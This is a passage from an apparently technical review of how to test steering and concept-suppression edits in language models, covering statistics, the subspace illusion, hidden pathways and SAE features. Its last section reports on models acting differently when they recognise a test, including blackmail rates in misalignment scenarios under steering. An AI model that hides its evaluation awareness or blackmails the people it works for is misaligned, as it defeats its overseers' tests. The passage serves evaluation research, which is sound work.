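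The forecast was less useful for finding large effects. The tenth of effects it predicted to be largest included only 18% to 23% of the effects that were actually largest. The size of an effect depended mostly on which behaviour was affected, because some behaviours, such as taking initiative, change easily under many kinds of steering. Ong and colleagues also ranked the behaviours by how much they had changed under other steering directions. Of the top five in that ranking, 42% to 54% were among the largest effects, compared with 25% to 34% of the forecast's top five. A forecast can therefore help researchers choose what to test first, but it doesn't justify leaving any behaviour untested.

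In principle, the formula could also cover projection, though Ong and colleagues tested its forecasts only for steering. Projecting out u changes the activation by −(u·h)u, so the predicted effect on behaviour j is −(u·h)(Wu · rⱼ). This effect is large only for texts that strongly express the concept, so it makes sense to test side effects on texts that mention guns as well as on unrelated ones.

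### How many tests to run

Testing many behaviours produces false alarms. If an edit changed nothing and a researcher ran 66 tests at the 5% level, about three would still come out significant (66 × 0.05 = 3.3). If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 97%.

Ong and colleagues handled this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × k/m, where k is its position in the list and m is the number of tests. That result and all those before it count as significant. With 66 tests, an effect needs a p-value below about 0.0008 if it is the only significant one, while the tenth of ten needs one below about 0.008. On average, no more than 5% of the effects reported this way should be false. In Gemma-3-4B, they ran 3,432 tests and reported 1,124 effects, so about 56 of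 these could be false alarms. Without a correction, 3,432 tests would have produced about 172 false alarms even if steering had no side effects.

This correction makes sense for reporting side effects, but not for claiming that there are none, because a stricter test detects less damage. A smaller sample also makes damage harder to detect, so a researcher could find no side effects just by asking too few questions.

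To show that a neighbouring concept is intact, a researcher has to choose the largest acceptable drop and show that the true drop is smaller. This is harder than finding no significant difference. Ong and colleagues ran a similar test on the correlation between a direction's cosine similarity to the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusals. The correlation didn't differ significantly from zero, but with only about 50 directions per model, they couldn't show that it was within 0.2 of zero.

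A researcher who claims that every neighbour is intact does not need to correct for multiple tests, because every test has to succeed. But more tests make the claim harder to establish. If ten independent tests each have an 80% chance of confirming that an undamaged neighbour is intact, the chance that all ten do is only 11%. A sensible compromise is to choose a few important neighbours in advance and test each with many prompts. The researcher can then screen dozens of other behaviours with fewer prompts, and use new prompts to retest any that seem to have changed.

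### How many questions to ask

Suppose a model answers 70% of archery questions correctly, and the researcher wants to show that an edit lowered this by no more than 2 points. If the edited and unedited models each answer a separate set of n questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about

1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / n)

Reducing the margin of error to 2 points takes about 4,000 questions per model. With 100 questions per model, the margin is 13 points, so the model could be seriously damaged even if the measured drop is zero.

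Asking both models the same questions is much more efficient, because questions that both get right or both get wrong add almost nothing to the uncertainty. Let b be the share of questions that go from right to wrong and c the share that go from wrong to right. The drop in accuracy is b − c, and for small drops the margin of error is about

1.96 × √((b + c) / n)

If 5% of the answers change between right and wrong, a margin of error of 2 points requires about 480 questions. If 10% change, it requires about 960. If the two models' answers are unrelated, 42% would change, and the number of questions needed goes back to about 4,000.

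For example, suppose the edited model answers 1,000 questions. It gets 30 wrong that the original model got right, and 20 right that the original got wrong. Accuracy drops by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so the true drop could be as large as 2.4 points and the researcher can't yet claim it is under 2.

With a margin of error of exactly 2 points, a test of an edit that did no damage would still fail to rule out a drop of more than 2 points about half the time, because the upper end of the interval is above 2 points whenever the observed drop is above zero. An 80% chance of ruling it out takes roughly twice as many questions, about 8,200 per model with separate sets or 980 with shared ones when 5% of answers change. If the edit really causes a 1-point drop, it takes even more questions.

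These numbers hold only if the questions are independent, so ten rewordings of one question give less evidence than ten different questions. Each answer must also stay the same when the researcher repeats the test. If the model chooses words at random, some answers can change without any edit, so the researcher should run the unedited model twice to see how many do.

### Plotting effect against damage

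Most edits have a strength setting, such as the multiple of a direction or the number of features removed. A result at one strength is hard to compare with other methods, because a weak edit does little damage but also has little effect on the target. It is better to test several strengths and plot the damage against the effect on the target.

For the effect, a useful measure is the share of target knowledge removed:

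(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − accuracy from guessing)

If a model scores 85% on four-choice questions about guns before the edit and 40% after it, the edit has removed 45 of a possible 60 points, since guessing would score 25%. Its effect is therefore 75%. The damage is the drop in accuracy on a neighbouring concept, reported with its margin of error. Plotting damage against effect gives a curve for each method, starting at zero for both. At a given effect, the method with the lower curve is better.

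Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, plotted curves like this for 23 methods in two Gemma 2 models. They aimed to add concepts to the models' answers, not remove them. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept. They measured side effects with eleven scores, including fluency, general knowledge, mathematics and social bias. They divided the loss on each score by that score's full range and averaged the results.

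Stronger steering generally caused more side effects. Some methods made the model express the concept more strongly than a prompt telling it to include the concept. But no method that steers activations had both a stronger effect and smaller side effects than the prompt. One such method, A-PSR, raised expression of the concept by 1.30 points in the larger model but worsened the eleven scores by an average of 12% of their range.

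This result doesn't depend much on counting the eleven scores equally. Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings. In over 99.8% of them, no method beat the prompt on both effect and side effects. When they put most of the weight on a few scores, this still held in 89% of cases for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

Anyone who wants to change what a model writes should compare the edit with a prompt. The comparison matters less to a developer removing dangerous knowledge, because a prompt leaves that knowledge in the model.

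Averaging the side effects can also hide damage. If an edit destroyed one of eleven abilities and left the others intact, the average loss would be only 9%. Improvements can cancel out losses, so a gain of 10 points on one score and a loss of 10 on another average to zero. Siu and colleagues avoid this cancellation by squaring the changes, averaging them and taking the square root, which gives 10 points in the same example. Neither average separates near neighbours from everything else, so a suppression study should plot a separate curve for each important test set.

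The curves can also change with the test prompts. Yang and colleagues repeated some of their tests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In the smaller model, steering with difference of means raised the concept's score by 0.31 points, the same as in English. But the answers' relevance to the question fell by 0.61 points out of 2, compared with 0.27 in English. A developer whose users write in several languages would underestimate the damage by testing only in English.

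### Setting a tolerance in advance

The best method can depend on how much damage is acceptable. Suppose two methods for suppressing firearms gave these results (the figures are invented):

| Target knowledge removed | Archery accuracy lost, method A | Archery accuracy lost, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |
| 50% | 0.6 points | 1.5 points |
| 75% | 1.8 points | 2.4 points |
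| 90% | 6.0 points | 3.5 points |

If the limit is a loss of 2 points, method A is better, because it can remove 75% of the target knowledge and method B can't. If the limit is 4 points, method B is better, because it can remove 90%. A researcher who chose the limit after seeing the table could favor either method.

The limit on unintended changes should depend on the purpose. An evaluator suppressing "this is a test" should be strictest about changes to reasoning and planning, whereas a developer removing weapons knowledge can allow more damage to get a larger effect. It can help to express the loss in more familiar terms, as Shilov and colleagues did by giving the equivalent cut in training computation.

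Before testing, the researcher should write down the smallest acceptable effect on the target, the largest acceptable loss for each important neighbour, and the number of questions. The upper end of the loss's margin of error, not just the observed loss, has to be within the limit. The researcher can then choose the strongest edit that meets the limits and check it on the held-out questions. If no strength meets all the limits, the method is not precise enough for this purpose.

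Researchers can also reject the worst settings before running any of these tests. Siu and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of the steered and unsteered models on ordinary instructions, and discarded any setting that changed them too much (an average KL divergence above 0.1). Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled. The filter takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write full answers, but it is a general measure, so an edit that damages only the model's answers about archery could easily pass it.

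Another way to reduce damage is to apply the edit only when the prompt seems relevant. Siu and colleagues tested steering only when the prompt's activations were similar enough to a reference direction. This filter usually reduced side effects while keeping a similar effect on the target. It worked less well for bias, because the bias prompts looked too much like ordinary ones, so the steering switched on when it shouldn't have. For firearms, a similar filter might keep the edit from affecting questions about autumn leaves, but it would be less likely to protect questions about crossbows.

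## Testing that the suppressed part carried the intended meaning

An edit can stop a model from answering questions about firearms, and leave its other answers unchanged, without removing the concept of a gun. This can happen when the edit changes the answers through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. The researcher can't detect the problem from the answers alone, because they match the intended result.

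### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how this happens with activation patching. To patch an activation h, a researcher runs the model on a second text, which gives an activation s, and copies part of s into h. Patching along a direction v of length one copies only the component along v:

h' = h + (v·s − v·h)v

If the model then answers as though the concept had changed, it can still be wrong to conclude that v represents the concept. The same mistake is possible with a projection.

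Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for texts about guns and 0 for other texts, but no later layer uses it. The second would strongly affect the answer if it changed, but it is 0 for every text. Projecting out either coordinate alone has no effect on the answer, but projecting out the direction (1, 1)/√2 does. This subtracts (0.5, 0.5) from a gun text's activation of (1, 0), leaving (0.5, −0.5). The second coordinate is now −0.5, a value that no text produces without the edit, and later layers respond to it. Other texts have the activation (0, 0), which the projection doesn't change. The edit therefore affects only gun texts, although neither coordinate influenced the answers before.

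In the paper's toy network, the third coordinate does carry the concept. The network turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, which equals x. Let x be 1 for gun texts. Projecting out (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), so the output is −1 + 1 = 0, the same as for a text without guns. Projecting out the third coordinate instead also gives 0, so comparing outputs can't distinguish the two edits. But after the first edit, the third coordinate still holds the concept at full strength, and any other part of the model that uses it would be unaffected.

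Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. In their prompts, two people appear, such as Mary and John, and then John gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". The model uses a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. They searched for this signal with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching changes the output as intended.

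In one MLP block, DAS found a direction that, when patched, reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average. Patching the whole block, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened the preference. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions inside the block have no effect on the block's output. If the direction represented the signal, removing the part of it that lies in those dimensions should have made no difference, but the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction found in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to make the model favour the wrong name, and still reduced it by 127.5% after a similar removal.

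Makelov and colleagues conclude that directions in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion, which is reassuring because most suppression happens there. Weight edits are more prone to the illusion because patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit to a weight matrix. An edit can therefore change the model's output about a fact even if the edited weights never stored that fact.

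### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, the developers of DAS (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) accept the geometry but reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, and that a good direction will often include some of that variation.

They argue that the test used on GPT-2 would reject even the correct direction in the toy network, which is the third coordinate. When x is 1 and the patched-in value is 5, patching along this direction changes the output from 1 to 5. Removing the part of the direction that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full change.

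However, this result depends on the vector's length. Patching along a line requires a vector of length one, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss worse, but it removes the loss. The test still can't distinguish the two directions, because the illusory direction also gives 5. The toy network has a single output, so only one line through the activation space can affect it, and removing the ignored part from either direction leaves that same line. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the block's output has 768 dimensions.

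Their other objection is that the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. Patching along the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, whereas good DAS directions in their own work gave the predicted answer about 85% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued in advance that counting only changed answers is too strict, because models often spread a signal over several components. Patching one component that halves the preference may not change the answer, but patching three of them together would.

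The two sides also agree that the toy network is ambiguous. Rotating its coordinates makes the "illusory" direction play the role of the correct one, so nothing in the network itself marks one of them as real. They disagree about how often the problem occurs in trained models. Whether the ambiguity matters for suppression depends on what the researcher claims. The toy edit blocks the output, which supports a claim that the network no longer acts on the concept in this task, but not a claim that it no longer represents guns.

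### Activations that no text produces

The value −0.5 in the example is divergent, meaning that the edit moved the activation outside the range that ordinary texts produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that this is hard to avoid. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Patching coordinates this way eventually produces a point outside almost any shape except a box lined up with the axes.

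In real models, they also found that mean-difference patching, SAE reconstructions and DAS all moved activations further from the natural distribution than natural samples are from each other.

Divergence is harmless if it lies in directions that later layers ignore. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that ordinary text never uses. The pathway may produce the expected answer for the wrong reason, or change behaviour that the researcher didn't test.

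Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect the pernicious kind. Normally nobody knows which interventions work for the right reason, so Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway is inactive on all the test prompts and activates only when an intervention pushes later activations beyond their usual limits. Switching the pathways off showed which successful interventions depended on them. The two researchers tested about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing "he" or "she" and choosing a singular or plural verb.

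One possible detector measures how far the edited activation is from the nearest natural ones. The alternative they propose looks at later layers:

1. Record the range of each later neuron over ordinary texts that lead to the same answer.
2. Run the edited model, and force every later neuron to stay within its range.
3. Measure how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears.

If most of it disappears, the answer depended on unusual activity. A variant first moves each later layer's activations towards combinations of values seen in ordinary text. It is meant for pathways that keep every neuron within its usual range and produce only an unusual combination. The AUROCs for picking out successes that depended on a planted pathway were:

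| Detector | Some neurons outside their usual range | All neurons within their usual range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to natural activations | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Limiting later neurons to their range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Limiting neurons and combinations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural activations was often worse than guessing at identifying genuine interventions, so interventions that worked for the wrong reason tended to look more natural than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can change an answer through a hidden pathway, while changing it through the model's normal mechanism takes a larger edit. Keeping an edit close to natural activations, as MANCE does, may therefore limit damage, but it doesn't show that the edit worked through the normal mechanism. The high scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because the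 detectors check for exactly the kind of activity that hidden pathways produce.

DAS readily found the planted pathways. When it could use pathways that pushed neurons outside their range, they accounted for 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task and between under 1% and 76% on the verb task, where the model's own signal is stronger. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers while DAS searched for a direction cut their share of successes on the pronoun task from at least 98.5% to under 5%. Even directions found in an unmodified model often activated planted pathways when Liu and Chen pushed the activation further than a normal patch would. Strong negative steering and clamping features far below zero carry the same risk.

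The problem looked much rarer in models without planted pathways, where at most 0.8% of ordinary successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. DAS in Qwen2.5-7B was an exception when it had to avoid the most obvious directions. In one setting, 49 of its 154 successes on the verb task showed signs of a hidden pathway. However, this check would have missed most hidden pathways that kept neurons within their usual range. On planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of those that pushed neurons out of range but at most 2.6% of those that didn't.

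These results partly support both sides of the dispute. A search that optimises for an effect will use a hidden pathway if one is available, as Makelov and colleagues feared, but ordinary interventions seldom seem to use one, at least one that can be detected. When suppressing a concept, the most suspect directions are therefore those trained to change the model's answers. Difference of means doesn't use the answers, so nothing in the method favours a hidden pathway.

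### Maps that fit anything

The claim that a subspace is the model's "firearms variable" is a small case of causal abstraction. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching part of the network. A map matches each variable to a part of the network, and researchers score it by how often patching the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

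*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be as complicated as necessary, any network can be matched to any algorithm. The main conditions are that different inputs give different activations and that some activation leads to each possible output. Roughly, the map can identify the network's input, run the algorithm itself, and choose an activation that makes the network produce the algorithm's answer.

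Their experiments agree with the proof. With flexible maps, language models with random weights scored 100% on the task with Mary and John, though they had learned nothing. The smallest trained models, which can't do the task, also matched the algorithm. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough, so a map's complexity is somewhat informative. But nobody has a principled rule for trading off a map's complexity against its accuracy.

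Restricting the map to linear functions removes this problem. A linear map can't memorise every input, so a good match is evidence about the network itself. It misses any concept that the network doesn't represent linearly, but so far this limitation seems small. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known pretrained large language model with a causal variable in a non-linear representation, although small recurrent networks do have such variables. Days of the week may be represented as a circle, which needs two dimensions, but those dimensions still form a flat subspace.

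Success with a projection or LEACE is therefore stronger evidence that the suppressed part carried the intended meaning than success with a powerful neural network, which might change the model's answers in the intended way whatever the model represents. But linearity isn't enough, because the subspace illusion can occur even with a single direction. For any method that searches for a direction by its effect, a useful control is to repeat the search on a copy of the model with random weights. If the search also succeeds there, the original success is no evidence that training produced the concept.

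### What feature labels and discovery scores establish

Researchers who use SAEs usually choose features by their labels or by a score for how closely each feature tracks the concept. Labels and scores describe when a feature is active, but they don't establish what suppressing it does.

An SAE typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, too many for people to inspect, so language models write the labels and other language models often grade them. Kim, Lee and colleagues point out in *DECODE* (2026) that nobody has a correct set of labels to compare these with. Different models often write contradictory labels for the same feature, and different grading methods can disagree about the same label. Agreement is better evidence that a label is correct, but models may agree because they share a bias.

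Kim and colleagues separate faults in the label from faults in the feature. A label can miss a piece of spelling or a context shared by the texts that activate the feature. For example, a feature labeled "firearms" might be active only on firearms in news reports. The feature itself may have no coherent pattern, or two features may divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary. Relabeling can fix the first kind of fault, but the second requires a different feature or SAE.

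Even an accurate label doesn't predict the effect of suppression. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) had Gemma 2 9B complete a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. The model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Setting the feature with the highest discovery score to zero barely changed that probability, but doing the same to the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. They chose this example after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

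They also prove that no score based only on natural texts can determine the effect of an edit in general. For example, suppose the second coordinate, h₂, is 0 in every natural text. Then a model that outputs h₁ and one that outputs h₁ + 5h₂ give the same output on every text. Any correlation measured or probe trained on those texts will also be identical for the two models, but editing h₂ has no effect on the first model's output and a large effect on the second's.

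A researcher with access to the model can do better by using its gradient, which estimates how the output would change if the activation moved slightly in the direction of the edit. Computing the gradient takes one extra backward pass per prompt. Guo and colleagues tested this on four combinations of model and SAE. When they set single features to zero, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases where it changed at all, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no change for a feature that is active only on earlier tokens.

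Gradients help find features with large effects, but those features don't necessarily carry the intended meaning. A feature that helps the model read any question would also have a large gradient on questions about guns.

SAEs with a frozen random encoder or decoder are another useful check on discovery scores. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), probes using the best five features for a concept scored only 3–8% lower with these SAEs than with fully trained ones. Another version, in which training could slightly adjust the random decoder directions, reconstructed activations about as well as a trained SAE. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, a few will follow almost any concept by chance. A researcher who finds five "gun features" should run the same selection on a random SAE and suppress its best five features too. If the results are similar, they came mainly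 from using labelled texts to select features, and training the dictionary added little.

### Tests of meaning

No single experiment can establish what a direction means, but several can each rule out a particular rival explanation. These experiments work for any kind of edit but are simplest to describe for a projection.

The first check is to repeat the edit with control directions, to rule out that any edit of the same size would have had the same effect. In 4,096 dimensions, projecting out one random direction removes on average 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length. If projecting out the firearms direction removes 2% of the squared length, a fair control has to remove about 82 random directions. Random directions are still an easy control to beat, so it is better to also test the direction of an unrelated concept, such as weather, estimated in the same way and scaled so that the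 edit moves each token's activation by the same distance.

In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) erased negation, sentiment and entailment from BERT with LEACE and compared the results with matched random controls. At layer 11, erasing negation reduced the distance between matched pairs of texts by 9.9%, compared with 0.1% for the control. This is weak evidence by itself, because removing what separates the pairs is bound to bring them closer. The behavioural tests were more useful, and 8 of 11 checks for specificity succeeded. Billa says one of the failed checks used a task that was too easy to reveal a drop, since BERT's accuracy on it was 96.3% before the edit.

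Transfer tests check whether the edit removed only particular words or a style of question. The researcher leaves the edit as it is and asks about guns using descriptions without gun vocabulary, other formats and other languages. If an edit fitted to English also stops the model from answering questions about guns in Spanish, it probably removed more than English words. A failure to transfer is harder to interpret, because the model may have separate representations of guns in the two languages. In that case, the edit removed a real part of the concept but not all of it.

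Swapping a value is a more demanding test than removing it. The researcher patches in the value from another text and checks that the model gives the new answer while its answers about other attributes stay the same. *RAVEL* (2024) is a benchmark that tests whether methods can isolate one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, by changing it inside the model. If a story mentions a rifle, patching in the value from a version with a bow should change the answer to "Does the weapon use gunpowder?" from yes to no. The answers about who is holding the weapon and where should stay the same. General damage is unlikely to explain a successful swap, because a damaged model might fail to answer but probably wouldn't give the correct new answer consistently.

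In *RAVEL*, the best method tested on Llama 2 7B was DAS with a training objective that combined several tasks. However, optimising for swaps is also how DAS finds hidden pathways. The evidence is more convincing if a direction estimated another way, such as by difference of means, also passes the swap test.

To rule out that the direction reflects only one set of texts, the researcher can estimate it again from texts with a different origin and wording, then compare the two estimates. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, but exceeding that doesn't show that two estimates capture the same thing. Noël's evaluation-awareness directions had a cosine of 0.37, far above chance, but were still mostly different. The researcher can also remove one estimated subspace and check whether the target answers that depend on the other disappear.

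The two sets of texts must not share a confound. If both come from internet forums, the two estimates may agree only because both picked up forum style. The researcher should also use the same method for both estimates.

A double dissociation rules out the possibility that gun questions are just easier to disrupt than others. The term comes from neuropsychology, where one patient may lose ability A but keep B, and another shows the reverse. Suppose suppressing firearms lowers accuracy by 45 points on gun questions and 2 points on archery questions. This could happen because archery questions are easier, so any disturbance would affect them less. But if suppressing archery with the same method lowers accuracy by 40 points on archery questions and 3 points on gun questions, that difference in difficulty can't explain both results.

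Finally, writing predictions down before the test rules out explanations invented to fit the results. Predicting that the model will do worse on gun questions isn't very informative, because many kinds of edit would have that effect. The best questions are those where the intended meaning and a plausible rival would lead to different answers. If the direction represents guns, the edited model should do worse on a museum's description of a musket but not on a forum post about knitting. If it represents forum style, the opposite should happen. Someone who doesn't know which prediction the researcher favours should score the answers.

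### The tests applied to firearms

Suppose a researcher pairs 500 stories about pistols and rifles with the same stories about knives and bows, and projects out the difference of means. Accuracy on new questions about guns falls from 85% to 40%. The researcher then runs the tests, with these invented results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Unrelated direction, edit of the same size | Gun accuracy falls from 85% to 83% |
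| Gun questions in Spanish | Accuracy falls from 80% to 46% |
| Swapping the rifle for a bow | 72% of answers about the weapon change correctly, and 4% of answers about other details change |
| Direction from museum catalogues | Cosine of 0.81 with the original |
| Suppressing firearms | Archery accuracy falls from 78% to 76% |
| Suppressing archery | Archery accuracy falls from 78% to 39%, and gun accuracy from 85% to 82% |
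| Written prediction that fireworks will survive | Fireworks accuracy falls from 75% to 48% |

General damage, English vocabulary, one style of text and fragile questions are all poor explanations of the result, but the last row contradicts the claim that the direction represents guns. Guns differ from knives and bows in several ways, including their use of an explosive. If the museum catalogues compared muskets with swords, they had the same confound, and the two estimates agreed because they shared it. Testing on archery couldn't reveal the problem because archers don't use explosives.

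The researcher has to test that explanation. If the model also fails questions about dynamite and quarry blasting, the direction probably includes explosives in general. Adding stories about fireworks and dynamite to the texts without guns should then give a narrower direction. The researcher has to repeat the tests on this narrower direction with new questions, because the old ones influenced which stories were added.

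Each test excludes a different explanation, so six good results out of seven don't make up for the failure or show that the edit is mostly precise. If the researcher can't find a better direction, they can accurately say that the edit suppresses guns and other uses of explosives. Such an edit might be enough for a developer worried about weapons, but not for someone who wants to know whether the concept of a gun causes a particular answer.

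### What remains unconfirmed

Even if every test succeeds, the direction could represent something that coincides with guns in all the test material. The researcher found the problem with explosives only by thinking of fireworks. Guns might have another property that none of the neighbours had, such as requiring a licence to own. More varied neighbours make this less likely but can't rule it out. The problem is worse for the concept "this is a test", because texts that suggest a test often also suggest that someone is watching.

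Passing these tests also doesn't guarantee that the edit works through the model's usual mechanism. An edit that works through a hidden pathway could pass a swap test if it keeps every neuron within its normal range, and none of the detectors in Liu and Chen's study found such pathways reliably. Their experiments covered interventions that change a concept's value, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. It is unknown how often a projection or a weight edit relies on a hidden pathway, or whether the problem is more common in larger models.

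A researcher can measure part of this risk by adapting that method. They would plant a hidden pathway in a copy of the model, choose a direction that suppresses gun answers only through that pathway, and run the same tests on the direction. If it passes, then passing the tests is weak evidence that the original edit used the model's own representation of guns.

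## Two published suppressions, judged by these tests

Two published conclusions about language models depend on researchers having suppressed the right concept. Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 to see how the model behaves when it doesn't recognize that it is being tested. Another group suppressed features labelled as deception in a Llama model, which then claimed to be conscious much more often.

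### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic describes how it tested the model, reports a substantially better safety profile than earlier Claude models had. According to Hua's commentary on the experiments, *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic's researchers also found that evaluation awareness increased during post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. SAE features related to evaluation, including one for "AI safety", became active more often. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from the model recognising that it was being tested.

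Anthropic steered the model with the directions of SAE features and with directions derived from contrast pairs, such as a sentence announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real scenario. Anthropic tested the effects in honeypot scenarios, which give the model an apparent opportunity to misbehave, and in audits that run over many turns of conversation. Hua reports that steering reduced how often the model wrote that it was in a test.

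Neither kind of direction matches the target exactly. A novel is fictional without being a test, so a direction for fiction may also represent the idea that actions in the scenario have no real consequences. If the "AI safety" feature helps the model represent why blackmail by an AI would be harmful, suppressing it could make blackmail more likely even in a model with no awareness of tests. The wording of the pairs also matters, as Noël found for evaluation-awareness directions in other models.

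If the edited model misbehaves more, an evaluator can conclude that awareness had been improving its test results only if the edit didn't cause the misbehaviour in some other way. If the model behaves as well as before, that is reassuring only if the edit removed the awareness.

A model that mentions tests less often may still represent them. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers audited it with a method that translates activations into text. One language model describes an activation in words, another reconstructs the activation from the description, and training rewards accurate reconstructions. The descriptions showed cases in which Opus 4.6 represented the situation as a test without saying so.

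In many other models, counting how often the model mentions being tested wouldn't work at all. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness in most of the open-weight models it surveyed on similar scenarios. It also found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was. Even in capable models, awareness disappeared when the researchers deleted instructions about the model's own thinking from the system prompt. An evaluator could delete such instructions as a second way to reduce awareness. If steering and the shorter prompt change behaviour in the same way, the change is less likely to be a side effect of the steering vector.

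### A model with known awareness

Nobody has an independent record of when Claude registers a test, so it is hard to say whether an edit has stopped it. Hua and colleagues avoided this problem in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* by training a model to be aware of evaluation and to show it through a harmless habit. The work came from MATS, a programme that connects new researchers with mentors. It had four steps:

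1. Train the model further on documents that describe its behaviour. Some of these say that it writes Python type hints (notes in code about what kind of value a variable holds) during evaluation but not during deployment. The training also teaches it to associate a certain cue with evaluation.
2. Train it by expert iteration, which keeps a model's best attempts and trains it on them, to write type hints in evaluation settings.
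3. Confirm that it writes more type hints in evaluation contexts than in deployment contexts.
4. Add a steering vector, and check whether it acts as though deployed even when the cue is present.

The steering worked. Hua and colleagues had computed the vector from the model before any of this training, so it can't reflect the learned link between evaluation and type hints. This makes it more likely that the vector acts on a representation of evaluation that the model already had.

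Coding style is still a rival explanation. The original model already knew what type hints were, and code written for an examiner may be tidier than code written for everyday use. A vector pointing from evaluation to deployment could therefore push the model towards casual code, which has fewer type hints. To test this, a researcher can steer the original model with the same vector. If its type hints become rarer too, some of the effect comes from coding style.

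Even without that complication, the experiment shows only that steering can turn off a habit that depends on evaluation. Claude's awareness developed without anyone writing documents to instil it, and choosing whether to blackmail someone probably involves much more of the model than adding a type hint.

### The replication on GLM-5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, an open-weight model from February 2026. Its Model Transparency team used the blackmail scenario from Agentic Misalignment, a set of tests in which a model has a chance to act against the people it works for. The team had already seen signs that GLM-5 behaved differently when it recognised such a test.

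The details of the control vectors come from Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*. They are less certain than the fact of the replication, because the article is AI-generated and its only source is the team's post. According to the article, the team followed the method in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which adds a steering vector at every layer. Besides vectors for evaluation and deployment, the team also tested vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to either. One pair differed only in whether a woman placed a book on the top or the bottom shelf.

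The book vector reportedly changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector for evaluation awareness did. Steering towards the bottom shelf usually led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to no blackmail and many statements that the scenario was a test.

Smith also describes effects that reversed as steering strength increased. One vector could make GLM-5 mention tests less often and commit less blackmail in the runs where it didn't mention them. If steering worked only by removing test awareness that had been reducing blackmail, blackmail should have become more common.

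The book vector's effect has at least two possible explanations. The vector may contain some of the evaluation direction, because the single pair of sentences used to make it may also differ in that respect. Adding a vector at every layer makes this worse, because the additions accumulate. In that case, awareness could still affect blackmail, and the book vector is a bad control. Alternatively, both vectors may affect blackmail through something other than awareness, in which case we learn little about awareness from the original experiment.

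A researcher could distinguish these explanations by projecting the evaluation direction out of the book vector and scaling the result back to the book vector's original length. If the modified vector no longer affects blackmail, the overlap was probably responsible. If it works as well as before, the second explanation becomes more likely. Removing evaluation directions derived from several wordings would be better.

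Showing that the intended vector is special also requires comparing it with many unrelated ones. Suppose a researcher compares an evaluation vector with 19 unrelated vectors of equal strength. If the evaluation vector has no special effect, it has a 1 in 20 chance of changing the blackmail rate the most, so coming first is significant at the 5% level. With only three unrelated vectors, it would come first by luck a quarter of the time. If two of the 19 change the rate more than the evaluation vector does, its chance of ranking third or better by luck is 3 in 20, which is too high to rule out luck.

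Comparing a vector only with random directions can make its effect look more specific than it is. *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* is an informal forum post about steering a Qwen model towards the idea that a machine is grading its answers. When a commenter reran the experiment, steering with a random direction left behaviour close to the unsteered level. If GLM-5 reacts the same way, someone who tested only random directions would conclude that the evaluation vector had a specific effect and would miss the problem with the book vector.

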